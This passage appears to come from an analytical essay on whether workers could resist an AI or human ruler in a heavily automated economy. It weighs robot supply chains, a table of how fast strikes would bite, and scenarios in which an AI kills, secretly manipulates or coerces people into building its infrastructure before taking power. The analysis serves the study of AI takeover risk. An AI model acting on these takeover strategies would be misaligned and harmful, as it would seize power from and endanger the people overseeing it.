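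This makes the shortage of chips much less urgent, even if Lee is right that restarting chip production would take decades. But the power stations would need repairs sooner, so robots would have to be able to do them from the start. There would also have to be enough robots to rebuild the rest of the supply chain. If the smallest complete supply chain took 50,000 people, the invented figure used earlier, about 17,000 robots working 5,000 hours a year at human speed could replace them, not counting time spent repairing each other. AI chips are harder to make than drone chips, so the true numbers may be much higher.

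China is building humanoids fast enough that there could soon be enough robot bodies, but the robots are far from skilled enough. An AI that acted too early would be gambling that its robots could learn the missing skills before too many robots broke down.

An AI might take that gamble if waiting looked more dangerous. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might threaten the first. An AI that left people alone would therefore face a growing risk.

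But an AI strong enough to kill everyone could probably stop people from building a rival without killing them. Cotra likewise argues that AI systems could plausibly rule while people still did key physical work. They could manipulate or coerce some people into building the infrastructure that would eventually replace them, perhaps in secret. AI Impacts doubts that an AI could enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills, because there are so many of them in so many places. But it might not have to, since most people in the chip industry already work for wages without asking who will use the chips. They would need persuading only if they found out that an AI had taken over.

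The supply-chain argument is a reason to expect an AI to delay killing people, but a much weaker reason to expect it not to seize power. The people it kept alive could strike, but they would face the same obstacles as under a human ruler.

Workers might also not know whether a strike would work. Cotra expects a period in which robots and AI do most of the work, people do odd tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. They could find out by striking, but if they turned out to be replaceable, they would have shown the AI that it could manage without them.

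### How long a refusal takes to bite

A refusal succeeds only if it does serious damage before the ruler can replace the workers, force them back or wait until they run out of food. The table gives estimates of how long the damage takes. Except for those on the Berlin strike and the lifetime of AI chips, the figures come from the invented examples in earlier sections or are rough guesses.

| Who stops work | What happens | Time |
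|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | nobody carries out the order | the same day |
| Remote operators | robots that need help every nine minutes stand idle | half an hour |
| Power, gas and water workers | the city shuts down, as Berlin did in 1920 | one or two days |
| Repair technicians | half the robots have broken down | 25 days |
| Drone assemblers | a stock of a million single-use drones runs out | seven weeks |
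| Chip makers | existing AI chips wear out | five to seven years |

The repair figure uses the robots from the earlier fleet example and assumes that they fail at random, so half of them would have stopped after about 350 working hours. The drone figure assumes that an army uses 19,000 a day, the earlier figure for Ukraine. An army that rationed its drones could make its stock last longer.

Workers also differ in how quickly they can be replaced. A new drone assembler needs only weeks of training, so a ruler with a million drones stockpiled could probably restaff the factory before running out. Chip engineers are among the slowest to replace, and their refusal could eventually be devastating, but the ruler would have years to threaten or bribe them before the existing chips failed.

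Repair shows how people can remain necessary and still lose most of their power. If all the technicians in the table walked out, the ruler would lose half the robots in less than a month. If robots could make 99% of the repairs themselves, the fleet would still fail without its last few specialists, but losing half of it would take a hundred times as long, or about seven years.

Designers and process engineers fall somewhere in between, because how soon their refusal would matter depends on the enemy. An army whose drones become useless within four to eight weeks would soon suffer if its engineers refused to update them. A ruler who used drones only against unarmed civilians might manage with the same design for years.

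A coup can be over within days, so only the first three groups in the table could stop one in progress. Assemblers and chip makers could at most weaken the government that followed. Software is already replacing remote operators, and drones could replace many soldiers. Power and water workers would keep their leverage for longer, but they would have less against a ruler whose bases had their own generators and wells.
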